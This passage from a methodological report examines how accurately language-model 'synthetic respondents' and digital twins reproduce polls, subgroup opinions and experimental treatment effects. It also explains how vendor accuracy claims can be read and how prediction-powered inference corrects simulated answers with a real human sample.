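| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that preelection polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The synthetic respondents understated it even more, although the polls were a fairly easy benchmark to match.

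The lean can be separated from the rest of the error because the square of the RMSE equals the square of the lean plus the square of the remaining scatter. Without the lean, the synthetic figures still missed by about 6.0 points from race to race and the polls by about 5.1, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from the synthetic figures' stronger lean. Adjusting the personas to the 2024 result, a Republican win, may have contributed to that lean, but one election isn't enough to tell.

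The result deserves limited weight. Fourteen races on one night share the same national swing, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests, and the difference between nine winners and ten is negligible. The 8.3-point miss was on the margin between the candidates. In a two-candidate race, each point that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the typical miss on each candidate's share was only about 4 points.

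Elections should be the easiest case for this method, because party loyalty decides most votes and models have been trained on years of polls and election results. The synthetic respondents still did worse than polling averages that any official could have looked up. Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its publication. The study's release will allow a similar test on survey questions.

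### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Much of the enthusiasm for silicon samples goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023). They gave a language model short descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked it to predict each person's vote. According to Verasight, the predictions matched the real votes about 90% of the time. However, the descriptions included party and ideology, and most American partisans vote for their own party's candidate, so predicting votes from party alone would also have done well.

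Newer systems still do best on this sort of question. Morris and colleagues set out to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, which they call THESEUS. They drew 1,000 agents from census records and gave each one a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main news source, all estimated from about 15,000 real interviews. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each answer to 16 questions. Some of the average errors were:

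| Question | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Party preference for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Trade-off between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

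The errors on the first two are close to what another poll of 1,000 people would produce, which is a success. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in those answers, and the model has learned the connection. They are much weaker predictors of how someone would balance a budget. The Venezuela strike took place after the model's training data ended, so the model had no information about it.

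Eight of the 16 questions ask about laws or policies, and their errors average 7.0 points per answer option. A committee usually wants the total of "strongly support" and "somewhat support". The errors on those two options may cancel out or add up, so the analyst should ask the vendor for its error on the total.

Rent caps and driving charges resemble the entries in the bottom half of the table more than those in the top half. In Verasight's first test, the question closest to a rent cap was about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes to be built. GPT-4o-mini put the wrong side ahead, overstated support for both sides, and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

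Many real people have no opinion on obscure policy questions, and a system's maker can use the prompt to add that uncertainty if the simulated answers lack it. Morris and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to give "don't know" a probability of 18% to 35% on such questions. The instruction is sensible, but the resulting share of undecided people partly reflects the researchers' own guess. If a vendor reports that 20% of residents haven't made up their minds about the charge, the analyst should ask whether the prompt contained a number like that.

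Questions about people's own lives are harder still. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) used questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers, which reduced the risk that the testers would choose convenient ones. When 2,000 adults and their synthetic counterparts answered 52 single-answer questions, the mean absolute error was 14.5 points. The error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4. The model came within 2.5 points on whether it was acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, which divides people along party lines, but missed by 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. A legislature that used synthetic respondents to estimate how many constituents have struggled to get treatment would be relying on them for the topic where they were least accurate.

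More elaborate systems have improved accuracy only in some cases. In its second study, the Verasight team gave the model each person's voting history and view on tariffs, and switched to GPT-5. The predictions for Congress improved, but those for Trump's approval got worse. For THESEUS, making the model reason step by step through each agent's profile cut the average error from 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude barely changed the results, which suggests that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Giving the agents current news made the results worse, because they all moved toward the national figures in the briefing.

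One addition did help with recent events. The team asked the model to research how the whole country would answer, then shifted every agent's answer partway toward that estimate. But the model may find a published poll during this research, in which case the buyer is paying for a copy of that poll with a simulated sample size.

### Groups within the public

An overall estimate can be accurate even when the estimates for the groups within it are badly wrong. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a measure, and the two parties are the same size, so overall support is 50%. A system that estimates support at 76% among Democrats and 22% among Republicans would put overall support at 49%, only one point off, despite being wrong by 14 points for Democrats and 12 for Republicans.

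THESEUS was less accurate for party groups than for overall results. Its errors averaged 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, compared with 6.6 overall, because it pulled each group toward an even split. If most Republicans oppose a bill, a system with this flaw will tend to overstate how many of them support it. That can make the bill appear to have support in both parties, which is a claim lobbyists like to make to legislators.

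The Senate test had a milder version of the same fault. Measured against the CNN Voter Poll, the synthetic respondents got the direction of most demographic divides right but understated their size. They did worst among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

Pew got contrary results in September 2026, when its researchers compared synthetic surveys, made with digital twins, with high-quality polls. The surveys covered timely topics and factual knowledge, and the researchers checked whether the results changed with the AI model. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. It reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

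The way the systems collect answers may explain part of the disagreement. If a model gives a persona a 70% chance of supporting something but has to choose one answer, it may choose support every time, so a group that leans one way becomes unanimous. THESEUS and the Senate test used probabilities instead, which avoids this but can leave every group too close to the middle. This doesn't explain every result, because Morris and Leff collected single answers and their model still tended to understate popular answers and overstate rare ones. For now, a buyer can't assume that the gap between two synthetic groups is too wide or too narrow without testing the system that produced them.

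Simulated answers are least accurate for rare groups, even though sellers often present access to these groups as the method's main attraction. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with the answers of real people in the Cooperative Election Study across a broad set of policy issues. The models relied heavily on each person's party and used other traits much less accurately. Their performance dropped substantially for people such as Black Republicans, because the models had mostly learned what each label suggests, and a Black Republican's views on a policy may differ from both. Larger commercial models generally did better, but the researchers did not see improvement fast enough to suggest that the problem would disappear on its own.

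### Variety and prompt order

Synthetic respondents tend to answer too much alike, even when their average answers are accurate. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT came close to the average answers in the American National Election Studies, but its answers varied far less than real respondents' answers did. Shor and colleagues note that later work has generally cited the study as evidence that the method works.

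The lack of variety matters to a council because people with extreme views often decide what happens to a policy. Suppose residents rate the driving charge from 0 to 100. If half give it 10 and half give it 90, the average is 50, and both supporters and opponents will probably fill the hearing. If everyone gives it 50, the average is the same, but the hearing may be empty. If a simulation loses the spread of opinion, the council can't use it to tell which of these to expect.

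"Select all that apply" questions show the problem most clearly. Morris and Leff found that the model almost never chose 27 of the 77 options on such questions, although more than 5% of real respondents picked each one. One option that 40% of real respondents selected appeared in no synthetic answers. Cities often use this format to ask what keeps people from taking the bus. Synthetic residents might well agree on slow journeys and high fares but omit an obstacle that 40% of real residents would have selected.

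Synthetic respondents can also get the relationships between answers wrong. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and concluded that personas distort how strongly people's views on one subject go with their views on others. A claim such as "residents who support the charge also want more cycle lanes" therefore needs its own test, even if the system correctly estimates overall support for each.

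Results can also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the public. Shor and colleagues gave models the same facts about each respondent in the same words and found that changing only the order of the facts could move the overall result by 10 percentage points or more. A shift that large could have changed the advocacy group's rent cap result from 62% to 52%, and nobody reading the one-page summary would know. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt's results changed over three months, so a validation study from the spring may not apply to the autumn's model.

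An analyst can check for some of these problems before paying for any interviews. The vendor can run the same survey with the persona's traits in several random orders and report the whole range. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three more cheap checks:

- The model's estimate for the average person should lie between its estimates for the groups that make up the public. If it reports that 80% of renters and 50% of owners support the cap, a figure of 85% for all adults can't be right.
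- The same prompt should give similar results after a minor update to the model.
- Differences between groups should agree with what people who know the subject already expect.

A system that fails these checks isn't worth testing against real people. Passing them doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can give consistent, stable answers that misrepresent the public. The third check can also introduce bias, since officials who reject every result that surprises them will keep only the simulations that agree with them.

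### Outside the United States

Nearly all the evidence above is about Americans, whose opinions pollsters have measured unusually often and whose politics has two dominant parties. Qi and colleagues (2024) compared answers from GPT-3.5 with survey data from the United States, Germany and China. The simulations were more accurate for the English-speaking country than for the other two, for the two-party system than for the multi-party one, and for the democracies than for authoritarian China. They also predicted votes better than opinions.

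Current models handle other languages far better than GPT-3.5, which is now very old. But the best American results depend on party identity, which predicts less in countries where voters move between parties or have no real choice. Models also have less to learn from in places where few polls exist or where people are afraid to answer honestly. Where people are afraid, there may also be no trustworthy human survey to test against. An agency in Nairobi or Jakarta should therefore treat an American validation study as weak evidence about its own public, and ask for a test on local people in the language they would use to answer.

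### Reading a vendor's accuracy claim

StatSocial sells surveys of digital twins that it builds from data on people's behaviour. Its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points against published benchmarks from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for opt-in online panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The 3.3 figure is based on 30 studies, according to StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study*. This claim is more informative than many because it includes a measure, a number of studies and the benchmarks, but a buyer should still ask several questions about it.

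The first question is whether leakage lowered the error. The company should be able to list the 30 studies with the dates of the benchmarks and of its own predictions. It should also say how it chose the studies and whether it ran any others.

A buyer should also ask how many answer options the questions had, because the average error shrinks when there are many options with small shares. For example, a question about people's favourite news source might have ten answers, with real shares of 28%, 16%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 4%. A person who knew nothing about the topic and guessed 10% for each answer would have an average error of 5.2 points, which is within the range StatSocial gives for opt-in panels. A comparison between twins and panels therefore means little unless both answered the same questions.

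Some companies report accuracy as a percentage. If a firm defines accuracy as 100 minus the average error, the know-nothing guess above is 94.8% accurate. A ministry given a figure like Electric Twin's 96% should ask for the formula and for the score of a simple guess on the same questions.

Comparisons with election results need similar care. StatSocial's sheet gives Trump 49.2% and Harris 49.1%, against actual results of 49.9% and 48.4%. It is off by 0.7 points for each candidate but by 1.4 points on Trump's lead, which was 0.1 points among the twins and 1.5 in the election. Both error figures are correct, and sellers will prefer to report the smaller one. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence unless the company finalized its numbers before the election.

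An accuracy percentage may also be relative to how consistently people answer. Park and colleagues' digital twins reached 85% on the General Social Survey, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes as "relative accuracy". Because people don't always give the same answers when asked again two weeks later, Park and colleagues divided the twins' score by the participants' own consistency. If participants repeat 80% of their answers and a twin matches 68%, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This is a fair way to judge a twin, since it can't be expected to be more consistent than the person it imitates. But a reader who takes it to mean that 85 answers in 100 were correct will overestimate the twin.

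The 85% is also a measure of accuracy for individuals, while a committee usually wants percentages for a population. A set of twins can get most individuals right and still produce the wrong population percentages if their errors are all in the same direction. They can also get many individuals wrong and produce accurate percentages because the errors cancel out.

Finally, the system tested has to be the one on sale. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) that most published twins are built either from a few demographic questions or from surveys and interviews that researchers conducted for the purpose, while companies would mostly like to use customer data they already hold. We can therefore learn little about a twin that a vendor has built from loyalty-card records by looking at results for twins built from two-hour interviews. For the driving charge, the analyst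 could ask the vendor for the current version's question-by-question results on local policy questions, including the ten questions it got most wrong.

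## Testing predictions of how people will react to a measure

If the council adopts the driving charge, some drivers won't pay it on time, and the city's analyst will want to know whether a reminder letter would help. In this example, 60% of drivers pay the nine dollars within a month without a letter. The vendor simulates drivers' responses to the letter and reports that the share would rise to 70%. A letter costs 60 cents to print and post, so a rise of 10 points would bring in 90 cents per letter and cover the cost. A rise of 5 points would bring in only 45 cents, and the city would lose an average of 15 cents per letter.

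The 10 points are a treatment effect, the difference between what people do with a measure and what they would do without it. Researchers measure such effects with randomised experiments. They would send the letter to a random half of the drivers and compare the two payment rates. A simulation imitates this. The software writes a persona prompt for each driver, describes the unpaid charge, and adds the text of the letter for one group only. It asks the model how likely each person is to pay and compares the averages:

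$$\text{predicted effect} = \text{average with the letter} - \text{average without it}$$

Some researchers run every persona both with and without the message, which no experiment can do with a real person. This keeps chance differences between the groups out of the result.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A good record on surveys is weak evidence that a system can predict a measure's effects. Suppose 60% of people pay without a letter and 65% pay with one. A system that predicts 62% in both cases is off by 2 and 3 points, but it wrongly predicts that the letter has no effect. A system that predicts 45% and 50% is 15 points too low both times, but it correctly predicts the 5-point increase.

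Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older language models predict the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in a climate experiment. The models predicted each person's beliefs, policy support and pro-environmental action on 100-point scales. On individual answers, they were nearly as accurate as ordinary regressions trained on the real data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points against 23 to 24. But their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions' (roughly 9 points against 4).

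Li and Ji then chose between prompts as a vendor might, picking the one that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no climate message. That prompt made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error for pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Better models may have smaller errors, but any vendor that tunes its system on last spring's survey and then sells predictions about a letter will face the same problem.

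### Seventy survey experiments

The main evidence in favour of predicted effects comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, whose held-out test of GPT-4 came up earlier. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, told GPT-4 to answer as the participants would, and compared its predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

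*Nature* published the final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in 2026. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. The held-out test shows that leakage can't explain all of that accuracy.

The predicted effects were also too large, about double the actual ones according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology's economics school. You can't see this from the correlation, because a model that exactly doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. If the city halves the vendor's 10-point estimate, the letter would lose money instead of paying for itself.

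Predictions can also correlate highly with the real effects and still be less accurate than a forecast that nothing will happen. Many real interventions do very little, so that forecast is often nearly right. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested predictions of 156 effects from the archive that the original researchers had expected to find. They counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and 0.2 is a conventional threshold for a small effect). GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156. Predicting zero every time would have matched 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched.

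But GPT-4 also matched 16 effects that the zero forecast missed, and a model that didn't react to the experiments at all would have matched fewer than two by luck. Its predictions therefore contain information about the effects, but they exaggerate the effects' size, which hides that information. Measured by squared error, GPT-4's raw predictions were only 10% better than predicting zero. When Shao and colleagues rescaled each prediction by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the improvement rose to 66%.

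However, an analyst would need a correction factor suited to the specific model. Shao and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, on two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. On an index of beliefs about what other people think, real participants moved by 0.35 standard deviations and simulated participants by less than 0.07. Halving the simulated effect because GPT-4 tends to exaggerate would have made the estimate less accurate.

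### Effects that people never showed

The tests so far measure how well predicted effects correspond to real ones, but a policymaker may only want to know whether a measure has any effect. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, meaning the average effects of a single change. But where the original researchers had found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one, larger than chance would plausibly explain, in 68% to 83% of cases.

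Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the letter works and that it does nothing, and the simulation then shows a significant effect. Using the highest figure from each range gives a likelihood ratio of 0.81 / 0.83, or about 0.98. The odds that the letter works move from 1:1 to 0.98:1, so the analyst's probability falls from 50% to 49%.

Those two figures may belong to different models, and an analyst should get both rates for the model that the vendor uses before relying on any ratio. Here the pairing makes little difference:

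| Pairing | Effect shown when people showed one | Effect shown when people showed none | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of each | 81% | 83% | 0.98 | 49% |
| Most favourable | 81% | 68% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Least favourable | 73% | 83% | 0.88 | 47% |

The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, in which case the model was right and the study wrong. The 81% also counts only effects in the same direction as the human ones, while false effects can go either way. If half of the false effects went the wrong way, the ratio for the claim that the letter *raises* payment would be about 2, which would take the analyst from 50% to 66%. The ratio would be lower for a model that tends to expect measures to work.

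This can happen despite a correlation of 0.85 because a difference is significant if it is large compared with the chance variation in the sample. Simulated people vary less than real ones, and a vendor can generate as many as it likes, so even a tiny difference will be significant. A yes-or-no test also ignores the useful part of the prediction, which is its size relative to other predictions. The analyst should instead compare the predicted effect of the new letter with the effects the same system predicts for letters that real trials have shown to be useless. If it predicts 9 points for those, a prediction of 10 points for the new one is no reason to post it.

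Cui and colleagues also found that the models did less well on socially sensitive subjects such as race, gender and ethics, and on interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The models reproduced 46% to 63% of the interactions. Claims about who will respond, such as "the letter works best on young drivers", are claims about interactions.

### Digital twins in experiments

Park and colleagues put their participants through five published experiments and then ran the twins through the same ones. The twins' effects correlated at 0.92 with the participants', but with only five pairs of numbers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to above 0.99. The simulated effects were also far too large, though less so when the simulations had more information about each person. Simulations that used only demographic traits inflated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and twins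 with full interviews and survey answers inflated them by 4.9.

In one of the five experiments, real participants showed almost no effect. The demographic simulations produced a significant positive effect, twins built from survey answers produced a significant negative one, and twins built from interviews produced none. A buyer who saw only one of these results could not have told whether it matched how real people reacted. The interviews did not help with games played for real money, where the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

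The other large set of twins is *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which Olivier Toubia and colleagues built from about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that the team tested, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). In one failure, the twins showed the reverse of the sunk cost fallacy, people's habit of sticking with something because they have already paid for it. In another, every twin chose a safer option over a riskier one that paid more.

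These were classic experiments, which were probably in the underlying models' training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. On average, the twins' mean answer was about as far from the human mean as the mean of ten randomly chosen people would be.

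People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, and governments use this default effect when they enrol workers in pensions automatically. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one, where people did show it. If the researchers had run only the well-known experiment, they would have concluded that twins are a good way to test defaults.

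### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments measured answers to a question on a screen. A tax office or a health ministry cares about payments and appointments, and there is less evidence on how well models predict those. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers experiments conducted in everyday settings. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78% of 319 published field experiments, but did worse on those involving gender or places outside the West. Because all 319 were published, GPT-4 may have seen some of the results in training, which could account for part of the 78%.

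Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, used two trials that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, with official records of who got the vaccine. They fine-tuned (further trained) four open-weight models on 87,680 records from related vaccination experiments and surveys, roughly as a careful vendor would. In the part of the Swedish trial that they held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

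GPT-4o, without any extra training, predicted 4.2 points. That is an excellent forecast, and it is also the figure in the published paper, which came out before the model's training ended. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model had seen it. (Having seen a result doesn't guarantee reproducing it. The Swedish trial is in the public training data of OLMo 2, one of the four open-weight models, and OLMo 2 still got it wrong.)

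Li and Ji found a likely reason why behaviour is harder to predict than belief. In their human data, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11. In the simulations it was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 with one style of prompt. The models seem to have predicted people's actions largely from their predicted beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote the messages to argue the opposite, predicted beliefs generally moved the right way, but predicted actions moved in no consistent direction. A vendor might therefore correctly predict that drivers will find the city's letter persuasive but be quite wrong about how many will pay.

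### Whether past success carries over

A vendor with a much better record might show the analyst 20 earlier trials of letters in which its predictions came close to the real effects, and argue that the analyst can therefore trust its prediction for this letter. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't guarantee a correct answer on the next study. They draw on an econometric framework by Ludwig and colleagues, under which a researcher may replace human answers with simulated ones only if two conditions hold.

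One is that there is no leakage, which outsiders can't check for most commercial models because the training data is secret.

The other, stricter condition is that the model's errors must not change the estimate of the quantity of interest, and even small errors can change it. Suppose the vendor's system overstates payment by 3 points among drivers who get the letter and understates it by 3 points among those who don't. Its average error is zero, but it exaggerates the letter's effect by 6 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. An analysis that used those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

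To confirm that the errors are harmless for this letter, the analyst would have to know how real drivers react to it, and then the simulation would be unnecessary. The argument rests mainly on this circularity, which a longer record of past successes doesn't remove.

Small changes in the task can also matter a great deal. Hullman and colleagues point out that Cui and colleagues' success rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers differed notably from people's when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning of test items. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained specifically on the results of psychology experiments.

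Testing a simulation on the 20 letters gives weaker evidence about the council's measure than a drug trial gives about future patients. Neither guarantees what will happen in the next case, but the patients in a trial are meant to resemble the ones who will take the drug, and there are biological reasons to expect similar bodies to respond alike. The 20 letters are whichever ones someone happened to test, and the council may want a simulation precisely because its own measure is unlike them.

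The argument seems to limit what "validated" can mean. A policymaker who needs a probability rather than a guarantee can still learn something from 20 held-out successes with similar letters, but very little from 20 with opinion questions about climate change. Hullman and colleagues describe one case where the inference is sound. If the city lists every letter it might send, say 40 combinations of opening line, deadline and tone, and tests a random 12 on real drivers, the average error of the vendor's predictions for those 12 is a fair estimate of the average error for all 40, but gives no assurance about any single letter. This might be worth doing for an agency that sends letters every month, but a council with one letter in mind would do better to test that letter.

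### Choosing what to pilot

More modestly, defenders of simulation propose using the model to choose what to test and then testing it on real people. Hullman and colleagues accept this use for exploratory research, and the *Nature* team tried selecting interventions this way on its own archive.

Using the model to choose which letter to pilot can bring a large gain. Suppose the city has ten draft letters and can afford to pilot one. The true effects follow a bell curve around 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2. A letter chosen at random will raise payment by 3 points on average, and the best of the ten by about 6.1. If predicted and true effects correlate at 0.85, the letter that the model ranks highest will average about 5.6 points. The model doubles every effect, but that leaves the order unchanged. A bad choice wastes only one pilot, so the city can choose on fairly weak evidence.

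The 0.85 correlation is probably too high for this job. It comes from 70 experiments on many subjects, while the city has to rank ten versions of the same letter. Megastudies, which test many interventions on one outcome, are a closer match. On 15 of those, covering 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. If the correlation for the city's letters were 0.4, the top-ranked letter would average about 4.2 points, still better than a random pick. Bickley notes that the *Nature* team got the most accurate predictions by combining the model's forecasts with people's, so the analyst could also ask the staff who answer drivers' phone calls to rank the drafts. As with the party's campaign messages, the pilot should include one or two letters that the model ranked low.

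The city should not use the vendor's number to set the size of the pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, it needs about 350 drivers in each group. If the real rise is only to 65%, it needs about 1,470. If the city recruited 350 per group and the real rise was 5 points, it would miss the effect about seven times in ten, and might drop a letter that works. Batistoni and colleagues found that small pilots can mislead. In a fifth of the Swedish sample, the payment seemed to raise vaccination by 1.6 points, compared with 4.7 in the part they held back. In Ghana, the pilot made the larger cash payment look harmful when it had in fact helped. Models they trained on those pilots mostly repeated the pilots' mistakes.

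Some measures can't be piloted, such as a fuel tax, which a legislature can't easily charge to a random half of the country. A simulation may then be the only forecast available, but simulations can get responses to price wrong. Average demand among Toubia and colleagues' digital twins didn't always fall as prices rose, because of how the twins responded to free products. Before relying on a simulated response to a tax, a committee should at least ask for the system's predictions for past tax changes whose effects economists have already measured, including some that came after the model's training ended.

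## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

A vendor's record on past questions can't guarantee that its system is right about the next one. The council can address this by polling some residents about the driving charge and using their answers to measure the model's error on that question. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace it to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used for decades.

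### The poll of 400

Suppose the city polls 400 randomly chosen residents and 62% support the charge. The city gives the vendor each person's traits, such as age, district and car ownership, but not their names or answers. The vendor's system predicts yes or no for each person, and 68% of its predictions are yes. The vendor first reported 70% support, based on the system's 10,000 synthetic residents.

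The model was 6 points too high for the 400 people whose real answers the city has. The plain correction takes those 6 points off the 70%, which gives 64%. The general formula has a tuning weight, λ, which sets how much the predictions count:

$$\text{estimate} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \lambda f_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the 400 people in the poll, $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ supports the charge and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is the model's prediction for that person. $N$ is the 10,000 other profiles, and $\tilde f_j$ is the model's prediction for profile $j$. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction. A weight of 0 gives the poll's 62%, with no contribution from the model. A weight of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 70 + (62 − 0.5 × 68) = 63%.

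The same formula is easier to understand in a different order:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{poll result} + \lambda \times (\text{prediction for the 10,000} - \text{prediction for the 400})$$

In this form, the city starts with its own poll and adjusts it by some or all of the 2-point gap between the model's two figures. The gap suggests that the 400 happened to include a slightly smaller share of likely supporters of the charge than the city as a whole. The level of the model's predictions makes no difference. If it had predicted 38% for the 400 and 40% for the 10,000, the plain correction would still give 64%. An error that affects both groups equally cancels out, so even a badly biased model doesn't bias the estimate.

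"Unbiased" means that if the city repeated the poll many times with different random samples, the errors would average zero. A single poll of 400 people can still be wrong, and Hullman and colleagues find that researchers often overlook this.

### What the guarantee depends on

The method corrects the model's errors but not the poll's. If opponents of the charge are less likely to answer the phone, both the 62% and the corrected 63% will be too high. Recruiting the 400 through a link on the city's website would be worse, because the sample would be whoever chose to click on it. Weighting can help, but the result then depends on assumptions about why people answered.

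The 400 and the 10,000 must also represent the same population. Suppose the vendor's population table has too many young renters, who tend to support the charge. The model's figure for the 10,000 would then be higher than its figure for the 400, and the formula would carry part of that error into the city's estimate. The analyst should check the 10,000 profiles against the census before using the correction.

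The poll question has to be the one the council wants answered, and the model has to get the same prompt for the 400 as for the 10,000. If the vendor adds a news briefing to only one set of prompts, the errors no longer cancel.

The last condition is that the vendor fixes its model and prompts before seeing the 400 answers. If it instead adjusted the system until it predicted exactly 62% for those people but still 70% for everyone else, the measured error would be zero and the plain correction would leave the estimate at 70%. To learn from the poll, the vendor can divide the sample into parts, train the model on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this approach and finds that it gives more precise results than setting aside a fixed share of the answers for training.

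Leakage does much less harm here than in a validation test. A model trained on an old poll about driving charges may predict better because of it, but the city measures the model's error on new answers that were not in its training data. The city can therefore use a commercial model whose training data is secret.

### How many interviews the predictions are worth

A poll of 400 with 62% support has a margin of error of 4.8 points. The correction can reduce this if the model tends to predict yes for the particular people who say yes. The usual measure is the correlation between answers and predictions, $\rho$. From the variance formula that Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give, one can work out how many ordinary interviews the estimate is worth at the best weight:

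$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 400 / (1 − 0.25/1.04), or about 527 interviews. The table compares the tuned estimate with the plain correction, assuming that the predictions vary as much among the 10,000 as among the 400.

| Correlation | Best weight | Tuned: worth in interviews | Tuned: margin (points) | Plain: worth in interviews | Plain: margin (points) |
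|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 527 | 4.1 | 400 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 416 | 4.7 | 254 | 6.0 |

The plain correction barely improves the estimate at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.2, the city would have done better to ignore the simulation, because the correction makes its 400 interviews only as precise as 254 would be on their own. The 2-point gap between the model's two figures is partly a real difference between the groups and partly noise in the predictions, and a weight of 1 adds all of that noise to the estimate.

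*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the tuning weight for this reason. The method estimates the best weight from the data. When the predictions are poor, the weight moves toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the ordinary poll result. An analyst offered a "statistically corrected" figure should ask the vendor what weight it used and how strongly the simulated answers correlated with the human ones.

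Adding more synthetic residents barely improves the estimate. With a million profiles instead of 10,000, the tuned estimate would be worth 533 interviews instead of 527. Hou and Wang point out that repeated answers from the same profiles do not count as new profiles. If the vendor got its 10,000 answers by running 500 profiles 20 times each, $N$ is 500, and at a correlation of 0.5 the poll is worth only about 465 interviews.

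### Gains in real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used 100 human answers per question and four fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini. Without correction, the simulated averages missed the true ones by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. The tuned correction cut the average error to between 3% and 5%. The 100 human answers alone would also have been close, so the better test is how much precision the simulated answers added. With the tuned correction, the estimates were on average as precise as those from 101 to 107 human answers alone, and at best 114, on the diet question. With the plain version, they were only as precise as those from 57 to 68.

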